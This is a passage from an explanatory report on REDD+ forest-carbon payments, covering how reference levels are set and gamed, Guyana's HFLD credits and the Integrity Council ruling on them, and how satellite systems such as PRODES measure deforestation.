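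The assessors noted that selective logging reduces the carbon in a forest, so Brazil's figures for clearing logged forest included emissions that the loggers had already caused. Brazil replied that only a small part of its degraded forest was later cleared, and the assessors listed the matter as an area for future improvement. They also suggested that Papua New Guinea add dead wood and soil carbon to its reference level, but the country left these out for lack of data. The assessors found both submissions in overall accordance with the guidelines. A level that has passed this assessment is open to inspection, but the buyer still has to judge whether it is a good forecast.

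### The Green Climate Fund's pilot programme

The fund judged this with a scorecard. According to Forests News, CIFOR-ICRAF's news site, it gave applications to the pilot programme 0 to 2 points on some criteria and a pass or fail on others, and a single fail ruled out payment. A reference level above the historical average failed unless it qualified for the limited exception that Papua New Guinea used.

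The fund's board approved the first payment, $96.5 million for Brazil, in February 2019. Brazil had calculated reductions of 1.25 billion tonnes for 2014 and 2015. Because the fund would pay any one country for at most 30 million tonnes, Brazil offered only 2 per cent of these, or 25.1 million tonnes. The fund paid for 18.8 million tonnes of that offer, according to World Rainforest Movement, a campaign group opposed to REDD+. A similar deduction probably explains why Papua New Guinea is getting $3.70 a tonne when the pilot's official price was $5.

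Critics attacked the reference level. *Fears of a dire precedent as Brazil seeks results-based REDD+ payment* (Sax, 2019) reported that clearing in the Brazilian Amazon could double and the country would still qualify. This is correct, but it does not show that the fund overpaid. By Brazil's figures, the forest emitted about 274 million tonnes in 2014 and 288 million in 2015. A reference level of 293 million, less than a third of the one Brazil used, would have supported the same offer. The high level did more harm to the incentive, because results so far above the fund's limit made the payment a lump sum, as Norway's had become.

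Colombia's application raised a different problem. A country can choose to sell only the results from its good years unless it has to make up for surplus emissions in other years. The fund paid Colombia $28.2 million for reductions in 2015 and 2016. REDD-Monitor's *The Green Climate Fund Board discussion about Colombia's REDD funding proposal* (2020) quotes proposed conditions that would require Colombia to make up for 3.17 million tonnes of surplus emissions between 2013 and 2017.

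The pilot was due to run until 2022, but its money had run out by the end of 2020, according to the Green Climate Fund Independent Evaluation Unit's *Special Study on REDD+ results based-payment projects* (2024). The Green Climate Fund's *Policy for results-based payments for REDD+*, which replaced the pilot's terms, has stricter rules:

- The reference period must last 5 to 10 years, so Brazil would have to recalculate its 15-year average.
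- The reference period must end no more than five years before the results begin, and only a gap of two years or less earns points.
- A new level may exceed the previous one only because of better data or methods.
- If a country leaves out the last years of a results period, the fund deducts any emissions above the reference level in those years.
- The upward adjustment for countries with much forest and little clearing may not exceed 0.05 per cent of the carbon stock, half the old limit.

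The fund then takes 10 per cent off the tonnes offered, to allow for reversals, and multiplies the rest by the country's score out of 44. A country that offers 20 million tonnes and scores 33 is paid for 13.5 million. Most of the points are for complete, consistent and well-documented figures, so a historical average that is much too high can still score well if the country documents it carefully.

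### The five-year rule and its weakness

TREES, the main private standard for whole countries and states, uses a shorter period. Its owner is Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART). The version for countries with much forest and little clearing compares each year's emissions with the average of the five years before the programme starts, according to ICVCM (2026), a council that vets carbon-credit standards. Under such a rule, Brazil could not have used its clearing in the 1990s to earn credits in 2014.

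A short reference period is easier to manipulate, however. Suppose a government expects to join a five-year programme next year, and its reference level will be its average emissions over the previous five years. An extra tonne emitted now raises that average by a fifth of a tonne. The government gains that fifth in each year of the programme, which adds up to a full tonne of credits. With a 15-year reference period, it would gain a third of a tonne. Gosnell, Dickson and colleagues conclude in *The REDD+ framework for reducing deforestation and mitigating climate change* that gaming of reference levels has been a real threat to additionality. They still estimate, with medium to high confidence, that 60 to 100 per cent of reported reductions would not have happened without REDD+.

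### Over-crediting in single projects

Studies of private projects, which sell credits for protecting one site, have produced much lower estimates. Researchers can test these projects' baselines because similar land nearby often has no project. They usually use a synthetic control, which is a combination of several unprotected areas, weighted to resemble the project site before the project began. They then use later clearing in this combination to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project.

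Thales West, an environmental scientist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and his co-authors applied the method to 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon in 2020. The projects' baselines consistently assumed more clearing than occurred in the synthetic controls, partly because clearing had fallen across the whole region in the projects' early years. In 2023 they extended the work to 26 projects in six countries. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and in those for which the team could compare credits, only about 6 per cent of the expected credits corresponded to additional reductions in deforestation.

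Project developers disputed the 2023 results, as did Verra, the organisation that certifies most of these credits. They argued that the comparison areas did not face the same threats as the project sites, and that global satellite maps were too inaccurate for judging single sites. These are reasonable doubts about any one project, but they would overturn the overall finding only if the errors were in the same direction for most projects. That could happen if developers tended to choose unusually threatened forests.

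A newer study by another team covered 66 project units in 12 countries, again with synthetic controls. Eos' *Carbon (Ac)Counting* reported in October 2025 that 21 of the units had significantly less deforestation than their controls, and that one in the Brazilian Amazon had cut deforestation by up to 99 per cent. In 17 per cent of the project areas, deforestation was higher than in the controls. In 35 per cent of the projects, many of them in Colombia, the baseline was ten times the researchers' own estimate. Overall, real forest protection backed 13.2 per cent of the credits.

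That percentage does not apply to whole countries. A developer can choose a forest that few people wanted to clear, whereas a government has to account for the whole country or a large region. Government reference levels also usually start from recorded clearing, while a developer could forecast a surge in clearing that the site had never had. But governments, like developers, earn more from a high baseline, and a general fall in clearing can produce false credits for either, even if the original forecast was made honestly. Such errors are harder to detect in a country because it has no close match to compare it with.

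### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to agree on a formula in advance and calculate the reference level later, when commodity prices are known. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon has risen and fallen with the profitability of cattle and soybeans. Suppose the parties agree that a level of 100 million tonnes will fall by half a per cent for every 1 per cent fall in beef prices. If beef becomes 20 per cent cheaper, the level drops to 90 million, and a country that emits 60 million is paid for 30 million tonnes instead of 40 million. The buyer no longer pays for reductions caused by a slump in the beef market, and the country is protected if prices rise. Angelsen notes that it is difficult to get the formula right.

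The corridor approach, which Schlamadinger and colleagues proposed in 2005, replaces the single level with a range. Suppose the range runs from 120 million tonnes down to 80 million. The buyer pays almost nothing for the first tonne below 120 million, half price at 100 million, and full price from 80 million down. A country that emits 100 million tonnes would earn nothing against a single level of 100 million, but under the corridor it earns the equivalent of 5 million tonnes at full price. A country that emits 60 million is paid for 40 million under either system. The corridor spreads the risk of a wrong forecast, but it does little against inflation. If the country that emits 60 million gets the whole range moved up by 20 million tonnes, it earns the full price on another 20 million.

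Buyers can also discount the level itself when the data are poor. A 10 per cent discount on a level of 100 million tonnes costs the country in the example a quarter of its payment, because the credited reduction falls from 40 to 30 million tonnes. Discounting reduces the risk of overpayment and gives the government a strong reason to improve its data, but it makes the scheme least attractive to countries with weak monitoring, which may need the money most.

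None of these alters who proposes the baseline. Verra has begun to change this for projects. Under a method it released in 2023, it supplies deforestation data for a whole jurisdiction and allocates a share of the expected clearing to each project according to local risk. An outside body cannot observe how much forest would have been cleared without the project either, but it has less to gain from a high figure, provided its income does not depend on the number of credits sold. For countries, the UN rules let the government propose the level. A buyer who wants a lower one has to make it a condition of payment, as the Green Climate Fund did with Papua New Guinea.

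## Paying countries whose forests were not being cleared

The Green Climate Fund could pay Papua New Guinea against a largely historical reference level because the country had a substantial history of clearing. Guyana, which has more than 18 million hectares of rainforest, had almost no such history, losing an average of 0.022 per cent of its forest a year in the two decades before its first payments. It could therefore earn almost nothing under a historical reference level, however well it protected its forest. A higher level would allow larger payments, but the buyer might then be paying Guyana to keep trees that nobody was going to cut.

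Countries and provinces in this position are called HFLD (high forest, low deforestation), although the term has no standard definition. Forest Trends' *Alta cubierta forestal y mínima o nula deforestación* (2022), a Spanish-language guide, repeats the common complaint that REDD+ rewards places that cleared heavily in the past and can now clear less, and excludes places that kept their forests.

### Norway's agreement with Guyana

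Norway signed an agreement with Guyana on 9 November 2009 and promised up to $250 million by 2015. The money depended partly on how much forest Guyana cleared and partly on better governance, such as consulting indigenous communities and setting up independent monitoring of the forests. The two governments' *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009) contains the payment formula.

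The two governments chose a reference level of 0.45 per cent a year, halfway between 0.3 per cent, their estimate for Guyana, and 0.6 per cent, the average for tropical developing countries that were losing forest. They argued that this averaging would work if every forest country used it, because countries that cleared a lot would get levels below their past rates, which would offset the generous levels elsewhere. But Norway was already paying Brazil against Brazil's own average, so Guyana's generous level was not offset by a lower one for Brazil.

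In the note's worked example, Guyana clears 0.3 per cent of 15 million hectares. The reference level is 0.45 per cent, so Guyana avoids clearing 22,500 hectares. The governments assumed that each hectare held 100 tonnes of carbon (equivalent to 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide) and used the Amazon Fund's price of $5 a tonne of carbon dioxide, which gives a payment of $41.3 million. Guyana would have earned nothing if the reference level had been its own estimated rate of 0.3 per cent.

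The actual rate in the first reporting period was 0.056 per cent. On the same assumptions, and before any deduction for forest degradation, the possible payments for that year were:

| Reference level | Clearing avoided (hectares) | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45%, the blend agreed in 2009 | 59,100 | $108 million |
| 0.3%, the 2009 estimate for Guyana | 36,600 | $67 million |
| 0.27%, the level after a revision in 2011 | 32,100 | $59 million |
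| 0.022%, Guyana's average over 20 years | none | nothing |

Guyana had cleared about 5,100 hectares more than its real average. If payments had been based on that average, it could have earned only $6 million a year, even if it had stopped clearing forest altogether.

The estimate of 0.3 per cent was almost 14 times too high. The governments had little evidence to work from, since the studies they cited gave figures from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and they planned to revise the level when they had better data. Their figure for carbon density, by contrast, was too low. They credited only 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, although a study they cited found 351 tonnes in a typical hectare of Guyanese forest. The formula also set only a maximum for Norway's contribution, and the governments thought the contribution was unlikely ever to reach it.

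So Guyana qualified for money in a year when it cleared more than twice its usual area. Kaieteur News (2011) quoted a critic who said the country had an incentive to profit from expanding forestry while Norway paid it to reduce deforestation. Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011) reports that the governments changed the terms that spring. They cut the reference level to 0.27 per cent and agreed to reduce payments if clearing rose above 0.056 per cent and stop them at 0.1 per cent.

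The new rule probably affected Guyana's incentives more than the lower reference level did. On 15 million hectares, the gap between 0.056 and 0.1 per cent is 6,600 hectares. If Norway was paying $50 million a year, a fifth of its ceiling, Guyana would lose an average of about $7,600 for each extra hectare cleared within that range. Under the basic formula, at $5 a tonne, it would lose only $1,835 per hectare. The agreement could therefore give Guyana a strong reason not to clear more forest even if the reference level was far too high as a forecast.

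Gold mining pushed Guyana's annual rate of forest clearing to 0.079 per cent in 2012, when the gold price peaked, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (2025). That was about halfway to the rate at which Norway would pay nothing. Kaieteur News (2016) reported that the agreement expired in 2015 with some of its governance benchmarks still unmet. NICFI, Norway's forest and climate initiative, puts the country's total support for Guyana at about 1.5 billion kroner, or roughly $200 million.

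### Crediting a share of the standing carbon

Guyana then turned to the carbon market. For HFLD participants, the TREES standard adds a small part of the carbon in the standing trees to its usual five-year average:

crediting level = five-year average emissions + 0.05% × HFLD score × forest carbon stock

The score is less than one and depends on the share of land under forest and the rate of deforestation. The rule in effect assumes that, without the programme, forests would lose up to one tonne of carbon in every 2,000 each year on top of the usual emissions.

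This is a lot of carbon for a country like Guyana. NICFI's *Historic breakthrough for the forest carbon market* estimates that Guyana's forests store about 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and 0.05 per cent of that is 10 million tonnes. Guyana could earn credits for almost that amount each year by keeping its emissions at their past average.

The *TREES Validation Report* (2023) gives Guyana's crediting level for 2021 to 2025 as 21.0 million tonnes a year. Guyana claimed a reduction of 8.9 million tonnes for 2021, which implies that its forests emitted about 12.1 million. Most or all of the claimed reduction therefore probably came from the added carbon rather than from a fall in emissions. After deductions of 5 per cent for possible reversals and 15 per cent for uncertainty, Guyana was left with 7.1 million credits, according to figures in the *TREES Verification Opinion*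 (2023) by the auditor, Aster Global.

### Hess and the airlines

In December 2022, Guyana received the first credits issued under TREES. Aster Global's *TREES Verification Opinion* (2022) lists 40.9 million tonnes of claimed reductions, for which Guyana received 33.5 million credits.

The first big buyer was Hess, an American oil company with a share in Guyana's offshore oilfields. Hess (2022) agreed to pay at least $750 million between 2022 and 2032. The deal covers 37.5 million credits, according to the Guyana Chronicle's *Hess to pay US$750M for Guyana's carbon credits*, so the average price is at least $20. Stabroek News (2022) reported that Hess was to pay $15 each, or about $187 million, for 12.5 million credits from 2016 to 2020. The other 25 million would therefore average at least $22.50 each. Indigenous communities were to get 15 per cent of the money. Chevron has since taken over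 Hess, and Guyana's vice-president, Bharrat Jagdeo, said the agreement would stand.

Airlines are the other main source of demand. CORSIA, a scheme run by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, requires them to buy credits to cover part of the growth in their emissions from international flights. Guyana's credits became eligible in February 2024, according to S&P Global (2024). The airlines' trade body, IATA, forecast that airlines would need 146 to 236 million credits for 2024 to 2026. By mid-2025 only 15.8 million were available, all from Guyana, according to CAPA's *ICAO approves additional emissions unit programmes for CORSIA*. The shortage continued in November 2026, when Jessop and Twidale (2026) reported in *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* that airlines might struggle to find enough credits to meet the scheme's requirements.

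Paying for a threat that did not exist does more harm when the credits are used to offset emissions. An aid donor that makes this mistake wastes money, although a poor country may still benefit. But if an airline emits a tonne and cancels a credit for a tonne that the forest was never going to release, the scheme has permitted an extra tonne of emissions with no reduction to offset it.

### The dispute over future threats

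Supporters of HFLD credits argue that low deforestation in the past is a poor guide to a forest's future. A road, a mine or a rise in the price of gold can open a region to clearing within a few years, and guarding an intact forest costs money even when little is being cleared. Environmental Defense Fund's *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility* (2026) reports that 60 of 310 HFLD jurisdictions had periods of high deforestation between 2002 and 2020. A modelling study by Teo and colleagues (2024) projected that most of today's HFLD jurisdictions would exceed their historical deforestation baselines between 2020 and 2038. It judged the upward adjustments very conservative for the places at higher risk.

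The figure of 60 in 310 can also support the other side, because four-fifths of the jurisdictions had no such period in 19 years. TREES still gives every HFLD participant an upward adjustment, which could be right on average. Suppose ten regions of equal size each get credits for 0.05 per cent of their carbon. Eight face no threat, and two would each lose an extra 0.25 per cent a year without the programme. The credits match the total loss avoided if all ten regions join and the programme saves the forest in the two threatened ones. But those two have the most to gain from clearing, so they are the least likely to join. If they stay out, the credits for the other eight represent no avoided loss.

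A single country's later record does not show whether the payments protected its forests. If clearing stays low, the government can credit the programme, while a critic can say the forests were never under threat.

OGGN, a group that campaigns on Guyana's oil policy, asked what the credits represent when more than 5 million hectares of the country are licensed for logging. It also argued that some of the credits came from forests on the customary lands of Amerindian communities, which had not offered them for sale.

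Other HFLD countries have made similar claims for money. Forest covers more than nine-tenths of Suriname, Guyana's neighbour, and a 2019 declaration made in its capital, Paramaribo, called for more climate finance for such countries. Gabon, where forest covers almost nine-tenths of the land, was able to earn money by emitting less than its historical average, because it had a large logging industry whose emissions it could reduce. Under a 2019 agreement worth up to $150 million over ten years, Norway paid Gabon a first $17 million in 2021 because Gabon's emissions in 2016 and 2017 were below their 2005 to 2014 average.

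### The Integrity Council's decision

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) awards a quality label to credits that meet its standards. On 30 April 2026 it decided that the HFLD rule did not qualify in its current form. By then ART, which runs TREES, had issued 58.4 million credits under the rule, more than 40 million of them to Guyana. None of the 58.4 million can carry the label, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*.

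The council left the way open for a revised version. The decision itself, ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026), requires several changes:

- A participant must supply local evidence that its past emissions are a serious underestimate of future ones, or that its own earlier efforts had significantly reduced them.
- Independent auditors must confirm that the threat is significant, and check again each time the programme is renewed. They are to consider whether the expected rise is comparable in size to the upward adjustment.
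- Auditors must compare the participant's carbon stocks with other credible sources and publish the results.
- Participants must monitor their forests and make up for material reversals for 20 years from the start of their first crediting period.

The council also removed an inconsistency in the insurance against reversals. HFLD participants could set aside fewer credits because their past emissions had been steady, but they received the extra credits on the assumption that this steadiness was about to end. ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026) points out that these two justifications could hardly both be valid.

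The council was more lenient about rising emissions. A participant faces no penalty until its annual emissions are 15 per cent above the historical average. The council accepted that a country could clear somewhat more forest every year and keep its extra credits, but thought a persistent rise unlikely. It kept the threshold because forest emissions fluctuate naturally and it had no evidence for a better figure.

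The demand for outside checks on carbon stocks followed a UN assessment of Guyana's latest reference level, which is separate from the one used under TREES. Guyana first proposed 141.9 million tonnes a year. It had mistakenly added the carbon dioxide its forests absorb to its emissions instead of counting it as a removal. After the assessors intervened, the level for emissions fell to 32.7 million tonnes. Of this, only 11.0 million were average emissions from 2018 to 2022, and the other 21.7 million were an adjustment equal to 0.1 per cent of the carbon stock.

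Guyana cited population growth, new infrastructure and the forest clearing in 2012 to justify the adjustment. But the clearing rate that year was less than twice the average for 2018 to 2022, while the adjustment almost triples the country's emissions. The assessors still found the submission in overall accordance with the guidelines.

Requiring evidence of a threat should exclude some forests that nobody wants to clear. It also gives a government a reason to license a mine or plan a road before applying for credits, the incentive that worried Harstad. An auditor can confirm that a road is planned, but will find it harder to tell whether the government would have planned it without the credits.

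Airlines can keep using HFLD credits, because the council's label is voluntary and ICAO sets its own rules. ICAO's technical advisers recommended ART for 2027 to 2029, subject to a similar test. According to ICAO's *TAB Recommendations on Applications for Re-assessment and Material Changes* (2025), a programme must publish figures showing that its baseline is below business as usual or, for whole countries and states, that it has an equivalent safeguard against overestimating reductions.

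### Paying for the stock itself

A buyer could avoid the argument about threats by paying for standing forest. The two sides would have to agree on a definition of forest and measure its area each year, but they would not have to forecast clearing. At the customary $5 a tonne, buying Guyana's whole stock of 20 billion tonnes would cost $100 billion, 400 times Norway's ceiling, so the payment would have to be a small yearly rent. The buyer would also have to accept that most of the money goes to forest in no immediate danger.

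A rent of $50 million a year for 18 million hectares would pay Guyana about $2.80 a hectare. If Guyana lost only that rent when it cleared a hectare, the loss would be worth about $28 at a 10 per cent discount rate, far less than even cheap farmland. The rent alone would do little to deter clearing, so the contract would need a much larger deduction for each hectare cleared, as in Norway's 2011 rule. It would also need a buyer that did not want offsets, because a payment for standing forest does not identify any avoided emissions that an airline could count against its own. The buyer would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the forest to stand.

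## Measuring deforestation by satellite

Whether a buyer pays for avoided clearing or for standing forest, someone has to measure how much forest the country has lost. Satellites made this practical, because no government could survey millions of hectares on foot every year. An ordinary satellite image shows only the tops of the trees, but the buyer pays for tonnes of carbon dioxide, so analysts have to estimate the tonnes from the image.

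### From image to payment

Analysts start with images of the same land on two dates. A computer program or a person classifies each patch as forest or non-forest, and the patches that change from forest to non-forest make up a map of clearing. The map will include some false clearings and miss some real ones. To correct the total area cleared, analysts choose points at random and examine each one in sharper images or on the ground.

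Suppose a map of 1,000,000 hectares of forest shows 40,000 hectares cleared in a year. Analysts check 200 points inside the mapped clearings and find that 180, or 90 per cent, are real. They also check 600 points in the other 960,000 hectares and find 6 missed clearings, or 1 per cent. The corrected area is:

(0.90 × 40,000) + (0.01 × 960,000) = 45,600 hectares

The margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

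1.96 × √(40,000² × 0.90 × 0.10/199 + 960,000² × 0.01 × 0.99/599) ≈ 7,800 hectares

Nearly all of this error comes from the six missed clearings. Each represents 1,600 hectares, so finding a seventh would have raised the total to 47,200 hectares.

The next step is to multiply the hectares cleared by the carbon each one held. Field crews measure tree trunks in sample plots, and equations convert the measurements into estimates of carbon. At 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide a hectare, as in the earlier examples, the province emitted about 16.7 million tonnes. If its reference level is 52,000 hectares, it can claim a reduction of 6,400 hectares, or 2.3 million tonnes, worth about $11.7 million at $5 a tonne.

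The reference level also comes from maps. If it has the same margin of error, and the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(7,800² + 7,800²), or about 11,000 hectares. The claimed reduction is therefore 6,400 hectares, plus or minus 11,000, so clearing may have risen even though each area is accurate to within about 17 per cent. A large fall is much easier to establish. If the province had cleared only 26,000 hectares, the reduction would be 26,000, plus or minus 11,000.

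An error in carbon density matters less in this example, because the same density applies to both areas. If the true density is 10 per cent lower, there is still a reduction, but it is 10 per cent smaller.

Buyers usually handle uncertainty by taking a percentage off the claim, as when Guyana lost 15 per cent under the TREES standard. In the example, a 15 per cent deduction would leave credits for 5,440 hectares, while a buyer who paid only for the low end of the range would pay nothing. Deducting a percentage is reasonable for a buyer with many contracts, since random errors in different countries tend to cancel out, but it gives less protection against errors that all run in the same direction.

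Finally, an outside verifier repeats the country's calculations and checks a sample of the evidence. In particular, the verifier checks whether the country used the same methods for the reference level and the result. A sharper satellite detects more small clearings, so switching to one between the two measurements can create an apparent rise in deforestation or hide a real fall.

### PRODES and DETER

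Brazil's space research institute, INPE, has a yearly record of clearing in the Amazon that goes back to 1988. Its PRODES programme relies on people to interpret satellite images by eye. It counts the complete removal of primary forest (old natural forest), including forest that fire or logging has gradually destroyed. INPE now maps clearings larger than 1 hectare, but it excludes those of 6.25 hectares or less from the yearly rate so that the rate stays comparable with earlier years, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2024 é de 6.288 km2* (2024).

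The PRODES year runs from 1 August to 31 July. About three months later, INPE publishes an estimate based on the areas with the most clearing, and it completes the map the following year. For the year to July 2024, the estimate was 6,288 square kilometres. The final figure in INPE's *Nota técnica PRODES 2024 consolidada* (2025) was 6,518, almost 4 per cent higher. Forest cleared in August 2023 therefore first appeared in an official yearly total about 15 months later.

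Between 2000 and 2023, cloud prevented PRODES from observing an average of 277,000 square kilometres a year, more than 5 per cent of the region. The images for a single year were also taken over about six months on average, so some clearing could be counted in the wrong year. For the 2024 estimate, INPE added images from radar, which can penetrate cloud, and covered all the priority areas with images taken over 47 days.

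PRODES is too slow for inspectors who want to stop clearing while it is happening, so they rely on the DETER alerts, which date from 2004. According to Diniz (2015), the first version used images with 250-metre pixels and mapped only areas above 25 hectares, while the average clearing was getting smaller. The current version uses sharper images and can map areas down to about 3 hectares. In seven priority areas, a variant called DETER Intenso adds radar, which lowers the minimum to 1 hectare and provides new images every one or two days, according to the Brazilian research centre Inteligência Territorial.

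| System | Smallest area | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| PRODES | 6.25 hectares in the official rate | estimate after about three months, final figure the next year |
| DETER, first version | 25 hectares | almost daily images |
| DETER, current version | about 3 hectares | daily alerts |
| DETER Intenso | 1 hectare | images every one or two days, in seven areas |

DETER, the faster system, is less complete than PRODES. Almeida (2026), of INPE, reports that DETER detected 2,874 square kilometres of clearing in the year to July 2026, the lowest total in the series and 37 per cent below the previous year. That implies a DETER total of about 4,550 square kilometres for the year to July 2025. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) gives a PRODES estimate for that year of 5,796 square kilometres, more than a quarter higher. A donor who paid on the basis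 of DETER alerts that year would have missed about a fifth of the clearing estimated by PRODES.

In its *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026), INPE responded to claims that PRODES has a high error rate by saying that a senior auditor reviews the whole map and that outside institutions test its accuracy. INPE has an interest in defending its maps, but anyone who doubts them can compare them with others.

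### Independent maps and Norway's free images

The best-known alternative is Global Forest Watch, an online platform run by the World Resources Institute. It publishes yearly maps, produced by a University of Maryland program, that show the loss of trees taller than five metres worldwide. The maps are made up of squares of 30 by 30 metres, or 0.09 hectares, so they can register a patch about one-seventieth the size of the smallest clearing in the PRODES rate. Global Forest Watch (2026) announced in July that it was becoming Global Nature Watch. In Brazil, MapBiomas, a network of non-profit groups, universities and technology companies, combines alerts from official and independent systems and checks them against high-resolution images.

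For several years Norway paid for such images. From 2020 it gave the public free access to the American company Planet's images of the world's tropical forests, which were updated monthly and had pixels about 5 metres wide. About 36 of these pixels fit into one 30-metre square, enough to distinguish a logging road from a gap left by fallen trees. Global Forest Watch's *We Now Have Unprecedented Access to Satellite Imagery* (2020) valued the images at more than $40 million. According to NICFI, the programme had more than 37,000 registered users in 158 countries.

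The contract ended on 23 January 2025. On 1 April, Global Forest Watch removed both new and old Planet images from its site, as it explained in *Planet Imagery is No Longer Available on GFW* (2025). Norway had planned a new phase for 2025, but a bidder successfully challenged the award in court and the government abandoned the purchase, according to NICFI's *Norway cancels procurement for Tropical Forest Satellite Data Program*.

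In June 2026 Norway committed 90 million kroner to SEPAL, a forest-monitoring platform run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. NICFI's *Norway and FAO scale up forest monitoring for climate action* (2026) promises continued access to high-resolution images, including the old programme's archive, but does not announce a new monthly supply for the public. The archive helps a country reconstruct past clearing for a reference level, but it cannot show recent clearing.

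The American Landsat satellites (30-metre resolution) and the European Sentinel-2 satellites (10-metre resolution) still provide free images. KSAT, a Norwegian company that helped deliver the Planet images, warned in its *NICFI Satellite Data Program Statement* that free images of similar quality to Planet's may be unavailable until new European satellites begin operating in 2032.

### Why the sources disagree

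Two careful organisations can look at the same forest and disagree about whether clearing rose or fell. Global Forest Watch (2025) and Global Forest Watch (2026) compare PRODES with the Maryland data for the Brazilian Amazon:

| Measure | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PRODES | −31% | −12% |
| Maryland, primary forest loss without fire | +13% | −41% |
| Maryland, only patches of 6.25 hectares or more | −2% | −39% |
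| Maryland, only patches under 6.25 hectares | +30% | −43% |

The comparison excludes loss from fire, which would have widened the gap in 2024, a record year for fires. Patch size explains about a third of the remaining gap for that year, since small clearings grew quickly and PRODES does not count them. Different reporting years probably explain much of the rest. The PRODES year ends at the end of July, just before the height of the dry season, when clearing picks up. Forest cleared in September 2024 therefore counts toward 2024 in the Maryland data and 2025 in PRODES.

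Over the two years together, the sources nearly agree. The PRODES figure fell by 36 per cent, from 9,064 to 5,796 square kilometres, and the two Maryland changes combine to a fall of about 33 per cent. A contract that pays on several years' results therefore depends less on the choice of map than one that pays on a single year's.

Indonesia's forestry ministry reported 216,200 hectares of deforestation for 2024, up from 133,800, while the Maryland data showed 258,800 hectares of primary forest loss, down 11 per cent. Global Forest Watch suggests that the trends may differ because the ministry's year runs from July to June, while the Maryland data cover calendar years. Global Forest Watch's own alerts rose by 6 per cent between the ministry's two years but fell by 10 per cent between the calendar years. The different periods could explain why the official figure rose, but hardly why it rose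 by 62 per cent.

Estimates also differ because they define deforestation differently. Indonesia counts the conversion of plantation forest to other uses as deforestation, while the Maryland figure for primary forest excludes plantations. Maryland's broader figure for tree cover loss includes the harvest of a timber plantation, even if the company replants it the next month. Some national definitions require that land be legally designated for forest use, which satellites cannot detect.

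A change in measurement method can be mistaken for a change in deforestation. Auriga Nusantara, an Indonesian environmental group, reported that the country's deforestation rose by 66 per cent in 2025, to about 434,000 hectares. On a similar definition of forest, the Maryland data showed 410,000 hectares, but a rise of only 17 to 20 per cent. Auriga had introduced new methods in 2025 and switched from Planet's images to Sentinel-2, so part of the rise it reported is probably due to better detection. If payments had been based on a reference level measured with the old method and a result measured with the new one, Indonesia would have lost money for clearing that the old method missed.

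### What satellite images miss

Satellites are most reliable at detecting clear-felling in dense forest, where a closed canopy gives way to bare soil or pasture. Selective logging is harder to detect because it removes only some trees, and leaves from neighbouring trees soon fill the gaps. The Maryland program records a loss only if at least half the canopy in a 30-metre square has gone. The European Commission's research centre also counts lighter damage, in a separate category, so it reports a larger disturbed area.

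Fire on the forest floor can kill trees while the canopy above still looks green, and smoke delays detection even when the canopy burns. Some forest that burned in late 2024 therefore appears in the Maryland data for 2025. In Brazil, repeated fires can destroy the whole canopy, and PRODES then records deforestation. This gradual destruction made up 7 per cent of the clearing that INPE mapped in 2022 and 27 per cent in its 2024 estimate. Brazil's reference level leaves out degradation, so the official emissions appear in the year the canopy disappears, although the forest had been losing carbon for years.

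Carbon density is hard to measure because two forests with similar canopies can hold very different amounts of wood. Radar and laser instruments help, but researchers still need field plots to calibrate them.

The causes of deforestation are even harder to determine from satellite images. A buyer may see that a soya field has replaced forest, but cannot tell from the image whether the farmer had a permit or whether a higher payment would have stopped him.

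### Governments and their data

In July 2019 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, accused INPE of publishing false figures after its alerts showed a steep rise in clearing. INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, defended the data in public, and the government dismissed him in August. The institute kept publishing, and the official record confirmed the rise. PRODES recorded more than 10,000 square kilometres of clearing a year from 2019 to 2022, according to *Forest Guardians* (Pivetta, 2024).

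Indonesia's forestry ministry has been inconsistent about outside scrutiny. Mongabay's *Indonesia’s deforestation surges 66% in 2025, reversing years of decline* (2026) reports that when Auriga published its estimate for 2025, a deputy minister said the government welcomed the findings and was open to criticism. Six months later, during widespread wildfires, the ministry threatened criminal charges for unauthorised copying and use of map data that groups need to track deforestation and fires, Hanung (2026) reported in the Jakarta Post.

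The ministry had gone to court before to resist a Greenpeace request for map files (Eco-Business, *Indonesia’s forestry ministry takes Greenpeace to court over freedom of information request*). Under Indonesia's geospatial law, an official who improperly released such data could face two years in prison.

A government can withhold its own maps, but it cannot stop foreign satellites from photographing its forests, and researchers abroad can download the Landsat and Sentinel images without its permission. This limits how far it can understate clearing. After Global Forest Watch aligned the forest boundaries and minimum patch size, the University of Maryland's figure for Indonesia in 2024 was 12 per cent below the official one. If a government reported only half the real clearing, the gap would be much larger than that and easy to notice.

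A smaller understatement could go unnoticed and still be profitable. Suppose a country with a reference level of 100,000 hectares clears 80,000 and reports 72,000. It understates its clearing by only 10 per cent, but its credited reduction rises from 20,000 hectares to 28,000, which increases its payment by 40 per cent.

Governments also control information that images cannot replace, such as data from field plots, permits and the boundaries of concessions (areas licensed to companies). In November 2026, satellite images showed that 2,633 hectares of forest had disappeared from a sugarcane concession in South Papua after Indonesia promised to stop clearing forests for food and biofuel crops. *Papua forest clearing tests Indonesia's deforestation pledge* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reported that officials had not yet made clear whether the promise covered existing concessions.

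## Clearing that moves elsewhere or comes later

A buyer can use a good map to confirm that a country cleared less forest this year, but not to find out whether loggers cut more trees abroad as a result (leakage) or whether the surviving trees will burn in ten years' time (reversal). Both leave the atmosphere with a smaller benefit than the buyer paid for.

### How clearing moves

Leakage can happen directly or through prices. In activity leakage, the people whom a scheme stops from clearing forest clear it somewhere else. In market leakage, the protected area produces less timber, beef or soya, so the price rises and other producers, who may never have heard of the scheme, clear more land.

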